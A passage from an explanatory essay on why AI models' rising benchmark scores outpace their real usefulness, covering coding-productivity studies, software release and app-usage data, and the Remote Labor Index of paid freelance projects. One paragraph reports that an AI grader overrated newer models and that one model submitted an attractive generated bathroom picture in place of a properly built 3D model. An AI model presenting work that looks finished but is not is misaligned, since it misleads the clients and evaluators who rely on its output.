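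The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not reaching the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This difference fits Becker and colleagues' explanation for the slowdown in large, mature projects.

Part of the gain came from reducing human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble. He and colleagues also had no measure of the additional code's value to the company or its customers.

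### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers to measure how much of a gain in writing code remains by the time people can use the software. It matches developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week one year earlier. It uses earlier developers because by 2026 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. The tools included autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The next table shows the combined effect of all three.

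| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to weak links, the stages at which people still have to review, combine and launch what AI has written. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that has to follow it. If the two had equal weight, output would be

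output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. With code and human effort both at 1, output is 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises only to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are for illustration, but the result has a ceiling for any elasticity below 1.

The gain shrinks again when measured by how much people use the software. Demirer and colleagues tracked new programs on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. According to MIT Sloan, neither downloads nor user reviews increased in step with the number of apps. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time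 to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The figures also leave out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, which may be where AI helps most.

### Paid remote work

Evidence from software suggests that usefulness rises more slowly than a model's ability to write code. Progress on paid freelance work looks very different. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made from projects that clients had paid people to do. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 of them, including animations, floor plans and data analysis, which 358 freelancers supplied. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score is the share of projects that pass.

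In October 2025 the best score was 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by 10 November 2026. The score had doubled about every three months, which can't continue for much longer because two more doublings would take it well past 100%.

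Some of the improvement came from larger budgets and a second AI agent. The first models had $30 per project, while the Center for AI Safety later allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added an agent that criticized the first one's drafts until they improved. These changes make scores harder to compare over time, though a client might also pay more for better work. Only one model scored above 21.3%, the result for Claude Opus 5.5 in second place. GPT-6 Astra was third with 20.8%, even though it had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

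The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge calibrated on earlier models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while the human evaluators gave them 6.25% and 8.33%. It mostly ranked the models correctly but overrated the newer ones, sometimes because it missed faults that appear only when someone opens the files in the right program. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. If other automatic graders have the same weakness, test scores will rise faster than the quality of the work.

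Time horizons do not generalize to this kind of work either. METR's measure depends on tasks being harder for AI when they take people longer, but on the freelance projects, success rates did not fall as human working time rose. A model that can complete very long programming tasks may still be unable to transcribe a short piece of music.

Even the Remote Labor Index measures capability more than use. It leaves out work that involves talking to clients, physical labour, or results that take months to judge, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on this test and two similar ones to accompany real usefulness, but say the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over whole jobs.

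A client might also prefer to hire a person even when AI could do the project. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, reports that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. That suggests AI is changing what clients ask for, but it doesn't show how many projects clients have given to AI instead of freelancers. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the subject.

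### Impressive, useful and widely used

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says that models become more impressive as fast as people who expect human-level AI soon predict, but more useful only as fast as people who expect it much later predict. METR's first trial and the small rise in software releases fit this well, but the rise in the share of freelance projects completed, from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, does not.

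Revenue doesn't fit this view well either, because customers rarely pay several times as much each year for something useless. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest survey largely supports Patel but treats revenue as a possible counterexample, since it grew much faster than respondents expected.

However, spending can grow much faster than the benefit. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Some of this spending replaced money that had gone to Cursor, so the company's total AI bill rose by less. Buyers can also misjudge the benefit, as the developers in METR's first trial did when they believed that AI had saved them time. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much more useful AI has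 become, although it is good evidence that customers find it useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a gap even if benchmarks were perfect, because people and organizations need time to learn how to use models. The results from He and colleagues fit this. Developers wrote 1.51 times as many pull requests three months after they started using AI, and 1.99 times as many after nine months. But the models also improved during those months, so the later increase could reflect practice, better tools or both.

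Slow adoption and Erdil's doubts about benchmarks are different explanations for the gap. If adoption is the bottleneck, a model should become more useful as people learn to work with it, even if the model doesn't change. If benchmarks omit much of what real work requires, practice will help less, and usefulness will depend more on better models. METR's review by maintainers supports the second explanation for at least part of the gap. The maintainers reviewed the same code that the automated tests checked, so slow adoption can't explain why about half of the code that passed the tests was not good enough to accept.
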